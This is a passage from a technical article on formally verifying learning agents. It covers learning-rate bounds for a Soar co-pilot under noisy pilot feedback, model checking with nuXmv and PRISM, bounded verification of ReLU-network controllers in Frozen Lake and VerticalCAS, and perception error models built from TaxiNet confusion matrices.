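The rounded value stops at 97, because the remaining gap is 3 and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 rounds down to 0. The model checker would therefore prove that the value never exceeds 97, although the agent's actual value exceeds 97 after the tenth reward. If the agent had a rule that applied only at values of 98 or more, any proof about that rule would be vacuous.

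Rounding down doesn't affect falling values in the same way. At −97, the change of −0.9 rounds down to −1, so the value continues to −100. The rounded model therefore treats rewards and penalties differently, unlike the real update.

A safer method lets each whole number represent an interval, so that 97 stands for every value from 97 up to but not including 98. The model then allows every whole number whose interval the update could reach:

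```
VAR
  value  : -100..99;
  reward : {-100, 100};
TRANS
  10 * next(value) > 7 * value + 3 * reward - 10 &
  10 * next(value) < 7 * value + 3 * reward + 7;
```

After another positive reward, 97 can be followed by 97 or 98, and 98 by 98 or 99. This model includes every sequence of exact values that starts within its range, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the exact update. It also allows the value to stay at 97 forever despite constant rewards, whereas the exact value would reach 98 within two updates. A property such as "the value eventually reaches 98" would therefore fail with a spurious counterexample.

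Storing the learned values makes the model much larger. Twelve values with 200 possibilities each give about 4 × 10²⁷ combinations. The engineer can reduce this number to 1.6 billion by modeling the updates for one sensor and using free choices for the other two. If γ is above 0, the next learned choice may concern a different sensor, so the model should let Q′ take any value in its range.

### The project's proof of the learning agent

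Davis reports that the project proved every requirement for the learning agent, without specifying how the model represented the learned warning threshold. If the model contained only the threshold learned in training, the proof would no longer apply once a pilot taught the agent a different one. The proof would cover all later learning of this kind if the model let the threshold take any permitted value.

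*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 paper in which researchers automatically translated a Soar agent into nuXmv, including its symbolic rules and reinforcement learning components. This description fits more than one representation of learning. In Soar, a learned value is a number written in an ordinary rule, while the update is part of Soar itself. A translator that reads only the rules would therefore copy the current numbers and freeze them, unless somebody added the update or a free choice to the model.

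The 2026 study also suggests that translating learning is not yet routine. It covers three small cognitive models translated by hand, and describes adding chunking and reinforcement learning as future work.

The requirements that Davis mentions probably date from the version of the co-pilot that did not learn, since the project added learning to test the robustness of its method. In that case, the proof shows that learning did not violate the original requirements, but not that the agent learns the threshold its pilot wants.

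## How the error model limits the learning parameters

To prove that an agent learns what its pilot wants, an engineer has to assume something about how often sensor errors spoil the pilot's feedback. That assumption limits the learning rate, and a learner much simpler than Soar's is enough to show how. The calculations are original and do not come from the co-pilot project.

The learner has a single learned value, Q, for one sensor and one error range, such as Level 2 errors of the GPS. It warns when Q is above 0 and otherwise stays silent. After each Level 2 error it receives a reward r, which is +1 if the pilot wanted a warning and −1 if not, and it updates Q:

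new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

This is Soar's update with a discount rate of 0, except that the reward depends only on the pilot's wishes and not on what the agent did.

A sensor error can make the agent apply a reward to the wrong error level. Suppose the pilot looks out of the window, sees that the GPS position is only slightly off, and rejects the warning. If the measured error was in Level 2 but the true error was in Level 1, the agent counts the rejection against Level 2 warnings, even though the pilot may want them.

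### A bound that holds for any feedback

If α is between 0 and 1, the new Q lies between the old Q and the reward. A Q value that starts between −1 and 1 therefore stays there, whatever the sequence of rewards.

The argument applies to each update separately, so α may change between updates. It therefore covers simulated annealing, which Ganeriwala and colleagues tried for the co-pilot. Annealing starts with a high learning rate or temperature and lowers it gradually. A rate above 1 would break the bound. For example, with α = 1.5, a reward of −1 takes Q from 1 to −2.

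The bound also requires that each update changes only one value. In Soar, an update can change several values because they can share a rule. Suppose a general rule about GPS warnings contributes to both the Level 1 and the Level 2 value, and each level also has a rule of its own. If the Level 1 value is −1 and the Level 2 value is 1, a reward of +1 at Level 1 with α = 0.3 raises the Level 1 value by 0.6. Soar splits this change equally between the two Level 1 rules, so the general rule's contribution rises by 0.3 and the Level 2 value rises to 1.3. An engineer who uses shared rules needs a separate proof that the values stay bounded.

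### Why unrestricted feedback permits no proof of learning

Suppose the pilot always wants a warning, but the input generator may choose either reward at every step. The engineer wants to prove F G(Q > 0), which means that from some point on the agent always warns.

The proof fails for every learning rate α above 0 because the generator can send rewards of −1 until Q is no longer positive, then +1 until it is positive again, and repeat forever. With α = 0.25, three wrong rewards are enough to take Q from 1 to below 0. Setting α to 0 keeps the preference fixed but also stops the agent from learning.

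The engineer needs a limit on how many wrong rewards can come close together. A fairness assumption that correct rewards keep arriving doesn't rule out this run, because they do keep arriving in it. Limiting the overall share of wrong rewards isn't enough either. If α is 0.3 and two wrong rewards follow every 18 correct ones, only 10% of the rewards are wrong, yet the agent loses its preference at the end of every 20-reward round.

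### Wrong rewards in a row

Let k be the largest number of wrong rewards that sensor error can cause in a row. The engineer can work out k from the error model. For example, if a misreading lasts less than ten seconds and rewards arrive at least five seconds apart, a misreading can affect at most two rewards, so k is 2.

Each reward of −1 multiplies the distance between Q and −1 by 1 − α. If Q starts at 1, this distance is 2, so after k wrong rewards:

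Q = 2(1 − α)^k − 1

The agent still warns if (1 − α)^k is above 1/2, which means that α is below 1 − 2^(−1/k).

The agent must also be able to change its preference when the pilot does. If Q starts at −1, then after n correct rewards:

Q = 1 − 2(1 − α)^n

The agent warns again within n rewards if α is above 1 − 2^(−1/n). Both limits come from the same formula:

| Number of rewards | To survive this many wrong rewards, α must be below | To relearn within this many correct rewards, α must be above |
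|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.129 |

To keep warning after two wrong rewards and relearn within three correct ones, an agent needs a learning rate α between about 0.206 and 0.293. Soar's default of 0.3 is just above this range. At that rate, two wrong rewards lower Q from 1 to 0.4 and then to −0.02, so the agent stops warning. With α = 0.25, they lower Q to 0.5 and then to 0.125, so the agent keeps warning.

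A suitable learning rate exists only if n, the number of rewards within which the agent must respond to a change in the pilot's preference, is larger than k, the number of misreadings it must ignore. Two misreadings can produce the same rewards as a pilot who has changed their mind, so no learning rate can ignore both misreadings and also respond to the pilot within two rewards. Annealing doesn't avoid this trade-off, because once α has fallen to 0.05, the agent can withstand 13 wrong rewards but needs 14 correct ones to relearn.

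If a fault can cause wrong rewards indefinitely, no learning rate above 0 is low enough. The agent could instead ignore rewards when the measured error might belong to a neighbouring range. In the example ranges, Level 2 covers errors of 9, 10 and 11. If measurements are off by at most 1, the true error is certain to be in Level 2 only when the measured error is 10. If they can be off by 2, no measured value makes this certain, so the agent would never learn about Level 2.

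### How many correct rewards must come first

The limit for k assumes that Q starts at exactly 1, but a value that starts lower only approaches 1. The generator therefore also needs a minimum number of correct rewards, m, before each run of wrong ones.

The worst starting value is −1, because Q can never be lower and a higher start gives a higher result. After m correct rewards and then k wrong ones, Q is still positive if:

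(1 − α)^k (1 − (1 − α)^m) > 1/2

With α = 0.25 and k = 2, the left side is about 0.487 for m = 7 and 0.506 for m = 8, so the agent needs eight correct rewards. The results for other learning rates are:

| α | Correct rewards needed to relearn from −1 | Correct rewards needed before two wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.22 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 15 |
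| 0.30 | 2 | No number is enough |

A rate of 0.29 is within the window, but it requires almost twice as many correct rewards as 0.25. Every rate requires at least seven correct rewards. A rate of 0.22 is the best choice in the table if the agent has to relearn within three rewards.

The agent needs eight correct rewards only when Q starts near −1. Once it has the right preference, Q stays positive even after two wrong rewards. With α = 0.25, six correct rewards are then enough to keep Q positive through the next two wrong ones.

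The following nuXmv model combines the learner with a generator that sends at least eight correct rewards before each run of up to two wrong ones:

```
VAR
  q     : real;
  wrong : boolean;
  bad   : 0..2;
  good  : 0..8;
DEFINE
  reward := wrong ? -1.0 : 1.0;
INIT
  q >= -1.0 & q <= 1.0 & bad = 0 & good = 0;
TRANS
  4.0 * next(q) = 3.0 * q + reward;
ASSIGN
  next(bad)  := wrong ? min(bad + 1, 2) : 0;
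  next(good) := wrong ? 0 : min(good + 1, 8);
INVAR
  wrong -> bad = 1 | good = 8;
INVARSPEC bad > 0 -> q > 0.0;
```

The variable `bad` counts the wrong rewards in the latest streak, and `good` counts the correct rewards since the last wrong one. The `INVAR` line allows a wrong reward only after eight correct ones or as the second of a pair. The property states that warning remains the agent's preferred action after any wrong reward. It holds for α = 0.25 but fails for α = 0.3, for instance on a run where Q starts at −1, rises to 0.88 after eight correct rewards and falls to −0.08 after two wrong ones.

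### Unequal rewards

A designer might want unnecessary warnings to count for more than useful ones. Suppose a rejection gives −2 and an acceptance still gives +1. Q then stays between −2 and 1, and after k wrong rejections it falls from 1 to 3(1 − α)^k − 2.

Tolerating two wrong rejections now requires α to be below 0.184 instead of 0.293, while recovering from −2 within three correct rewards requires it to be above 0.307. No learning rate satisfies both conditions. The designer would have to allow six correct rewards for relearning, which leaves a narrow range for α, from about 0.167 to 0.184.

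Heavier penalties also affect what the agent learns when no sensor is in error. If a pilot accepts three of every five warnings, the average reward is (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2. At a low learning rate, Q settles near this average, and the agent stops giving warnings that the pilot usually accepts.

Rewards can also become unequal by accident. According to the Soar manual, Soar adds together all rewards present in the same cycle. If the pilot rejects a GPS warning and a Lidar warning at once, the agent may count −2 against its latest decision. With α = 0.25, this takes Q from 1 to 0.25, and one more rejection takes it below 0. The earlier limit for two wrong rewards then no longer applies, so the engineer should prove that each cycle contains at most one reward.

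The discount rate γ causes a similar problem. At Soar's default of 0.9, the next Q-value can be as low as −10, so a correct reward of +1 can move Q towards 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. A correct reward is certain to move Q towards a positive number only if γ is below 0.5. For warnings, setting γ to 0 loses little, because the pilot's answer already shows whether the warning was welcome.

### Two competing values

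The co-pilot compares two learned values, one for warning (W) and one for silence (S), and each reward changes only the value of the option it chose. If W starts at 1 and the agent wrongly receives −1 for k warnings, it continues to warn only while 2(1 − α)^k − 1 is above S. The limit on the learning rate therefore depends on what the agent has learned about silence:

| Value of silence, S | To survive two wrong rewards, α must be below |
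|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.134 |
| 0 | 0.293 |
| −0.5 | 0.500 |
| −0.9 | 0.776 |

An agent that has often received penalties for silence is hard to mislead but also slow to change. With α = 0.25 and S = −0.9, the agent still prefers warnings after ten wrong rewards. If the pilot really has changed their mind, the agent needs eleven penalties before it tries silence.

If only the pilot's answers produce rewards, S stays at 0, and an agent that stops warning gets no chance to relearn. Even after W has reached 1, two wrong rejections at the default rate of 0.3 permanently end the warnings.

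### Exploration

An agent can escape this trap by exploring, which means sometimes choosing an option that doesn't have the highest value. Soar's manual recommends Boltzmann or epsilon-greedy selection for agents that learn. Epsilon-greedy selection usually chooses the option with the highest value but occasionally picks one at random.

Because Boltzmann selection gives every option a nonzero probability, a nondeterministic model must allow both warning and silence at every Level 1 or Level 2 error, even if one is extremely unlikely. The limits on Q still hold, but they no longer determine what the agent does. For example, the property "the agent warns whenever W is above S" fails because the agent may stay silent while exploring.

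The model also allows runs where the agent never explores, so it does not guarantee that a silent agent will eventually try another warning. A fairness assumption can supply this guarantee by requiring that if Level 2 errors keep occurring, Level 2 warnings do too. The assumption is reasonable for Boltzmann selection at a fixed temperature T. When both values lie between −1 and 1, each option has a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^(2/T)). Because this bound is positive and does not change, the agent will, with probability 1, eventually warn again if it keeps having opportunities to do so.

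A model that always takes the option with the highest value avoids these difficulties, but it represents a different agent. Ganeriwala and colleagues translated three small cognitive models into nuXmv, including one of an agent that is both hungry and thirsty. In the version for ACT-R, another general framework for such agents, the agent eats first because the designer gave eating a higher utility, a number that plays the same role as a learned value. The nuXmv translation left out utility learning. If the real agent's choice were noisy, it would sometimes drink first, and a proof about a model that always eats first would not cover those runs.

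The engineer could switch exploration off during flight and keep it for training. Alternatively, the agent could explore on a fixed schedule, for example by giving a warning after every 19 silent Level 2 errors. The model checker can then prove that the agent warns at least once in any 20 consecutive Level 2 errors, and the engineer can tell the pilot to expect occasional test warnings.

### What probabilities add

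For a safety proof, it is enough to know which choices an agent can make, and a nondeterministic model can represent those. Raviv and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, argue that tools like nuXmv cannot effectively represent agents that choose at random. They are right that such tools cannot effectively represent how often each choice occurs.

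Their own method uses both kinds of model checker. They train an agent to cross a grid called Frozen Lake without falling into a hole, and use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate its probability of reaching the goal. At intervals, they also create a version of the agent that always takes the action with the highest learned value. If a non-probabilistic model checker finds that this version can fail, they use the counterexample to guide further training.

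On grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, agents given ordinary training had almost no chance of reaching the goal. Agents trained with the combined method had a much higher chance, although the scale of the results chart ends at 0.5. The experiment gives stronger evidence that counterexamples can improve training than that the resulting agent is dependable.

PRISM can also combine probabilities with nondeterministic choice. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) defines the two types of model involved. In a discrete-time Markov chain, each state has a probability for every possible next state. In a Markov decision process, each state has one or more actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. The actions themselves have no probabilities, so the choice between them is nondeterministic.

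A model checker can therefore calculate the highest or lowest probability of an event over all possible choices. In an example from *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), a script translates an agent's program into PRISM within tens of milliseconds. One query is for the maximum probability that the agent will ever execute "go left" and "go right" at the same time.

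For the co-pilot, it makes sense to leave the sensor errors and the pilot's answers nondeterministic and to assign probabilities only to exploration. The agent's formula determines how often it explores, so these probabilities are known exactly, whereas the frequency of GPS errors in a particular city is much harder to establish.

Such a model can give useful guarantees whatever the agent has learned. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses each option with a probability of at least 11.9%. The chance that it stays silent for 20 Level 2 errors in a row is therefore at most 0.881²⁰, or about 8%. But a fully trained agent at this temperature misses 11.9% of the warnings its pilot wants. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the miss rate to about one in 22,000, but an agent that favours silence might then need about 56,000 errors, rather than 20, to have a 92% chance of trying a warning.

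Giving probabilities to the rewards as well requires stronger assumptions. Suppose 5% of rewards are wrong and α is 0.3, so two wrong rewards in a row always end the preference for warnings. If the errors are independent, the chance of such a pair within 100 rewards is about 21%. If half of all wrong rewards are followed by another wrong one, the chance rises to about 73%, even though the error rate is still 5%. An engineer who knows only the average error rate can't tell which figure applies.

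Researchers have begun to use PRISM for Soar agents. NFM 2026's *Schedule* (2026), for a NASA symposium on formal methods, lists a May talk by Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues on a framework for translating stochastic Soar models into PRISM. Collins Aerospace, a partner in the co-pilot research, is the main contractor for the project that includes this work. The project studies attacks on people who use mixed-reality equipment, such as false alarms meant to overwhelm them, according to MATRICS's *Modeling and Analysis Toolkit for Realizable Intrinsic Cognitive Security*.

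The cognitive models in that project represent human users, whereas the co-pilot's Soar program represents the agent. The same approach could model the pilot, with some probability of overlooking a warning. The model would need data from real pilots, because no formula in the software determines how often a person misses a warning.

A PRISM model of a learning agent also has to store the learned values, since each reward changes the probabilities of the next choice. Two values in steps of 0.01 give about 40,000 combinations, which is manageable, but the rounding affects the results. At a temperature of 0.2, an error of 0.01 in one value changes the odds between warning and silence by about 5%. At a temperature of 0.01, the same error changes them by a factor of 2.7.

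## Agents whose decisions come from a neural network

The co-pilot's learned preferences are twelve numbers with known meanings, but a neural network that chooses actions can contain thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own, so a translator has no rules to read. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) treats the whole network as a formula and combines it with an environment model that leaves some choices open.

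The method applies to feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Neurons in the last layer output z itself. Because the graph of max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that its possible inputs divide into regions and a linear formula gives the output within each region.

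### The agent and its environment

The model has three parts:

- The agent is a set of actions and a function, prot, that gives the agent's action in each state. One or more ReLU networks compute this function.
- The environment is a set of states, each a list of real numbers, and a function t. For a state s and an action a, t(s, a) is the set of states that may come next.
- A set of initial states says where runs can begin.

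In a run, any member of t(s, prot(s)) can follow state s. This set has at most b members, where b is fixed.

The agent has no memory and reads the state directly, so the model has no separate sensor. To include one, an engineer can store both the true value and the reading in the state, and give the network only the reading. The environment then chooses a new reading at every step. For a sensor that may be off by 0.1, it could choose from the true value, 0.1 below it and 0.1 above it.

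A proof with these three options doesn't cover an error of 0.05. A network can respond well at both ends of a range and badly in the middle, so checking the extremes isn't enough.

### Why unlimited runs are undecidable

Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether it eventually reaches a given condition. They showed that such a system can imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will halt.

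The state stores the tape as two real numbers. The digits of one are the symbols to the left of the machine's current position, nearest first, and the digits of the other are the symbols to the right. If the machine writes a 2 and moves right, the state changes as follows:

| | Left of the machine | Current symbol | Right of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.12 | 1 | 0.201 |
| After | 0.212 | 2 | 0.01 |

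The new left number is (2 + 0.12)/10. Multiplying the right number by 10 gives 2.01, and the whole part, 2, becomes the current symbol. Piecewise-linear functions can carry out all these steps. The system therefore reaches the "halted" state exactly when the Turing machine halts, so an algorithm that could always determine whether the system reaches that state could also determine whether the machine halts.

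The difficulty arises because a real number can store unlimited information. Nondeterminism isn't the cause, since this system has one initial state and one possible next state at each step. Because the system has only one run, deciding whether it never reaches a state is equivalent to deciding whether it does, so safety over unlimited time is undecidable too. Proofs about particular systems are still possible.

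### Properties with a limited number of steps

To get a question that an algorithm can always answer, Akintunde and colleagues limit the number of steps. They use a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the branching futures of a state:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AXᵏ p | After exactly k steps, p holds on every branch. |
| EXᵏ p | After exactly k steps, p holds on at least one branch. |
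| AGᵏ p | p holds at each of the steps 1 to k on every branch. |

Formulas can be nested. For example, AX³ EX⁵ p means that whatever happens in the first three steps, at least one continuation leads to p five steps later.

The general problem is decidable and PSpace-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is also in coNExpTime, meaning that whenever a property fails, there is evidence of the failure that a computer can check in exponential time. This evidence can be very large because showing that a nested formula fails may require a whole tree of branches.

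Bounded safety properties such as AGᵏ p are easier to verify. A single run of at most k steps is enough to refute one, and a computer can check that run quickly, although finding it may take a long time. Verifying these properties is coNP-complete, as is proving that a network on its own never gives a forbidden output.

### One neuron as linear constraints

The verification tool turns the search for a bad run into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any values a solver finds that satisfy the whole list describe a counterexample, and if no such values exist, the property holds.

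A drone that is 1.05 metres off course can illustrate this. Its sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, and its network has a single neuron, which orders a correction of max(0, reading − 1). The air may be calm, or a gust may push the drone 0.2 metres further out. The property is that the drone is less than 1.22 metres off course after one step. The solver therefore looks for a run that ends at 1.22 or more:

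```
reading = 1.05 + e              -0.1 <= e <= 0.1
z = reading - 1                 (so z is between -0.05 and 0.15)

x >= 0                          x <= 0.15 * d
x >= z                          x <= z + 0.05 * (1 - d)

next = 1.05 - x + 0.2 * gust
next >= 1.22                    d and gust are 0 or 1
```

The four constraints on x represent the neuron. They reduce to x = z with z at least 0 when d is 1, and to x = 0 with z at most 0 when d is 0. The numbers 0.15 and 0.05 come from the range of z, which the tool has to calculate first.

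The variable `gust` represents the nondeterministic choice. When the branches have quite different formulas, the tool gives each branch its own switch and requires exactly one switch to be on.

One solution is e = −0.1, d = 0, x = 0 and gust = 1. The sensor reads 0.95, the network outputs no correction, and the gust carries the drone to 1.25 metres. With a perfect sensor, the correction would be 0.05 and the drone would stop at 1.20 metres. The same constraints also show that the property holds as long as the sensor never reads low by 0.02 or more.

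Here the error e can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The formal model allows only finitely many next states, but a search for one bad run can treat e as an ordinary variable with those limits. This is better than choosing three sample errors, and it adds no branches.

Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways to handle branches. The first puts all of them into a single program, as above. The second uses a separate program for each combination of branches, which gives bᵏ programs for k steps, and several processes can solve these at the same time. In the example, only the gust program needs a solver, because the drone can't end up beyond 1.05 metres in the calm program.

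### The frozen lake

The first experiment uses a small version of Frozen Lake, the game in which Raviv and colleagues trained agents on larger grids. The agent starts on tile 1 and tries to reach tile 9 without stepping into the holes at 3 and 7:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (hole) |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 (hole) | 8 | 9 (goal) |

The ice is slippery, so the agent may move in the direction it chose or in either direction at right angles to it. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

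Using separate programs, the tool proved in 111 seconds that the agent avoids the holes for up to ten steps. Using the single program, it took 58 minutes for eight steps and didn't finish nine within an hour. Parallel processing made no difference, because the tool could discard every separate program using only the calculated ranges.

The agent failed the second property, that it always reaches the goal at the last step. For ten steps, the tool found a counterexample in under half a second. However, this failure is not evidence of poor training. If a move against the edge leaves the agent in place, as in the standard game, then every choice on tile 1 can leave it there, so no agent can guarantee that it will leave the first tile.

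The example is useful for testing the tool, but the problem can be solved without the tool. There are only nine tiles, so an engineer could run the network once on each, record its choices in a table, and use an ordinary model checker to prove safety for unlimited time. The same method would work for a network in the co-pilot if it received whole-number errors. The illustrative generator has 32,955 possible inputs, and a computer can run a small network on all of them in seconds. The method doesn't work when the network receives unrounded readings.

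### Aircraft collision avoidance

The second experiment concerns VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, and each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Every second, the network in use scores nine options, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". (The paper prints feet per second, which would be faster than sound.)

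The nondeterministic choice is the pilot's response. After some advice, the pilot may accelerate vertically at anything from g/4 to g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The researchers replaced this range with its two endpoints and its midpoint.

At the start, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below and 25 seconds away, and the pilot's aircraft is descending towards its altitude. The property requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after exactly k seconds. The researchers checked each k from 1 to 10 separately.

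For a descent of 19.5 feet per second, the property held at every step. For 22.5, the tool found a counterexample at the third step. The network advises a climb each time, and the pilot responds with the gentlest permitted acceleration. The model's equations of motion give the intermediate values:

| Seconds | Vertical gap (feet) | Vertical speed (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129.0 | −22.5 |
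| 1 | 110.5 | −14.5 |
| 2 | 100.1 | −6.4 |
| 3 | 97.7 | +1.7 |

With the same advice and an acceleration of g/3, the gap would never fall below 105 feet. A test flight with a pilot who accelerated at that rate would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The time needed for a check depended heavily on how tightly the tool could calculate the range of each variable. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues reported in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020), the single program was the slowest method. In 2021 it was usually the fastest:

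| Version | Initial descent (feet per second) | Steps | Single program | Separate programs, one process | Separate programs, eight processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.5 | 6 | No result in 2 hours | 2,174 s | 797 s |
| 2021 | 19.5 | 6 | 0.18 s | 1.6 s | 1.7 s |
| 2021 | 19.5 | 10 | 0.48 s | 170 s | 172 s |
| 2021 | 39.5 | 10 | 1,302 s | 1,855 s | 1,109 s |
| 2021 | 43.5 | 10 | No result in 1 hour | No result in 1 hour | No result in 1 hour |

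Tight ranges help because a neuron needs no switch if the sign of its z is certain. They can also rule out some of the nine networks at a given step. Better ranges mattered far more than parallel processing. In 2020, the parallel method ran 2.7 times faster with eight processes. In 2021, it was no faster on easy cases and 1.5 to 1.9 times faster on the hard cases that both versions finished.

### What the collision-avoidance proofs leave out

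The proofs apply only to one set of trained weights, so the engineer has to repeat them after any further training, as with the co-pilot's frozen values. Extending them to weights that vary within limits would not be simple, because the product of a variable weight and a variable input is nonlinear.

The proofs also stop after ten seconds, when the other aircraft is still 15 seconds away, so they don't cover the moment when the aircraft pass each other. A near collision requires the aircraft to be close both vertically and horizontally, so the counterexample at the third second isn't a near collision. Covering all 25 seconds with separate programs would take 3²⁵ programs, or about 847 billion.

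The model of the pilot is quite narrow, because the pilot always follows the advice at once, with one of three accelerations. An acceleration between these values could lead to a slightly different altitude, where the network might give different advice. The model also leaves out silence, which caused trouble for the co-pilot.

The solver accepts a constraint as satisfied if the error is below one millionth. This hardly matters for a gap of 100 feet, but it means the method is exact only up to rounding.

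### Longer horizons and larger networks

Over-approximation can cover more steps than following every switch exactly. The tool calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach after one step, then uses this set to calculate the next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) used this approach to cover all the ways an encounter can end, for any aircraft movement within stated limits. Relaxing these limits could lead to unsafe encounters, but changing the networks' alerting could restore the guarantee.

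The disadvantage is that the excess in these sets tends to grow with each step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce it with a tool called CLIPPER. It encloses each neuron's output, and the equations of motion, between straight-line bounds. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, CLIPPER splits the problem into smaller cases, many of which a graphics processor can handle at once. On twelve standard problems, it gave a result for ten, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. These five problems show the range:

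| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Steps | CLIPPER | Two MILP-based tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 of 100 neurons | 20 (20 s) | 0.7 s | 562 s and 984 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 50 (5 s) | 0.5 s | 12 s and 111 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 of 500 neurons | 50 (10 s) | 79 s | 3,941 s and 16,348 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 neurons | 20 (2 s) | 15 s | Not supported |
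| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 neurons | 50 (5 s) | No result | Not supported |

The airplane's requirement does not hold, so the 15 seconds is the time CLIPPER took to calculate the reachable states. None of the tools gave a result for the quadrotor. CORA, which represents sets with more flexible shapes than CLIPPER's boxes, was faster on the unicycle problem, taking 13 seconds.

These results are a large improvement in speed, but a smaller one in the length of time a proof covers. Fifty steps of cruise control last only five seconds, half as long as the ten steps of VerticalCAS. The problems also contain very little nondeterminism. The initial state can vary, but only the unicycle has a stated disturbance after that, of at most 0.0001. None includes a sensor error that changes at every step, so their verification times are a poor guide to how long it would take to verify a system like the co-pilot.

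*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes methods for checking single decisions as the most mature. Such a check could prove, for example, that a robot with an obstacle ahead never chooses "forward" as long as the noise in its lidar readings stays within a stated limit. It needs no environment model, but an agent that passes it in every state can still fail over time as small errors accumulate. For checks over many steps, the survey names the growth of the state space as the main obstacle and uncertainty about the environment as an open problem. Agents with memory are even harder to verify, because the verifier must also work out which memories the agent could have.

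### Safety without a time limit

According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, tools that calculate reachable sets step by step cannot give guarantees for unlimited time, because their approximation errors compound. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes an alternative called VerSAILLE and illustrates it with airborne collision avoidance. An engineer first proves that a control envelope, a set of permitted actions for each state, is safe indefinitely. A tool then checks that the network always chooses a permitted action. This check considers one decision at a time, so it does not depend on a time horizon.

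In Frozen Lake, the envelope requires the agent to choose left on tile 2, up on tile 4, down on tile 6 and right on tile 8, and allows any move elsewhere. The agent can't slip into a hole on any of these four moves, and the other safe tiles aren't next to a hole. Any network that follows the four rules is therefore safe indefinitely, and checking a network takes four runs of it instead of a search through ten steps. The agent could continue to learn, as long as each new version passes the same check before use.

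This doesn't contradict the undecidability result, because a person has to find the envelope and no algorithm can do so for every system. Sensor error makes the envelope harder to find, because the network's choice must be permitted in every true state that could have produced the reading, and sometimes no such choice exists. If the agent's sensor can confuse tile 2 with tile 4, the agent needs a move that is safe on both, but tile 2 requires left and tile 4 requires up.

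## Deriving error bounds for learned perception from data

In the illustrative co-pilot model, a working sensor's error is at most 2 units. An engineer can often take such a limit from the sensor's datasheet, but no datasheet gives one for a neural network that processes camera images, because the network's error depends on the scene, the light and the training data.

A mathematical model of the whole chain, from the scene to the network's output, is rarely practical. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that perception networks can have billions of parameters and that the images vary with surroundings that are hard to model precisely. Many researchers therefore replace both the camera and the network with a perception abstraction, a simple model of which estimates they may return in a given true state. The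 abstraction can list the permitted estimates, or give each one a probability or a range of probabilities.

### One table of errors, three models

Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided a set of images into bright and dark ones and counted the network's estimates for each true state. The counts below are for bright images of an aircraft near the centreline, excluding those where the network got the distance wrong. "Left" and "right" mean a heading more than about 12 degrees off the centreline.

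| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 964 | 44 | 30 | 1,038 |
| Left | 4 | 233 | 0 | 237 |
| Right | 3 | 1 | 258 | 262 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. An engineer could convert it into any of the three models, with the estimates in the order straight, left, right:

| True heading | Set of permitted estimates | Probabilities | 95% intervals |
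|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight, left, right | 92.9%, 4.2%, 2.9% | 91–94%, 3–6%, 2–4% |
| Left | Straight, left | 1.7%, 98.3%, 0% | 0.5–4.3%, 95.7–99.5%, 0–1.5% |
| Right | Straight, left, right | 1.1%, 0.4%, 98.5% | 0.2–3.3%, 0.01–2.1%, 96.1–99.6% |

Each set contains every estimate that occurred at least once. Each probability is a count divided by the total for its row. The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain the true probability in at least 95% of samples if the images are independent.

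In one image, the aircraft was heading right and the network returned "left". Without that image, the set for "right" would contain two estimates instead of three. The probability of the error would fall from 0.4% to zero, and the upper bound of its interval from 2.1% to 1.4%.

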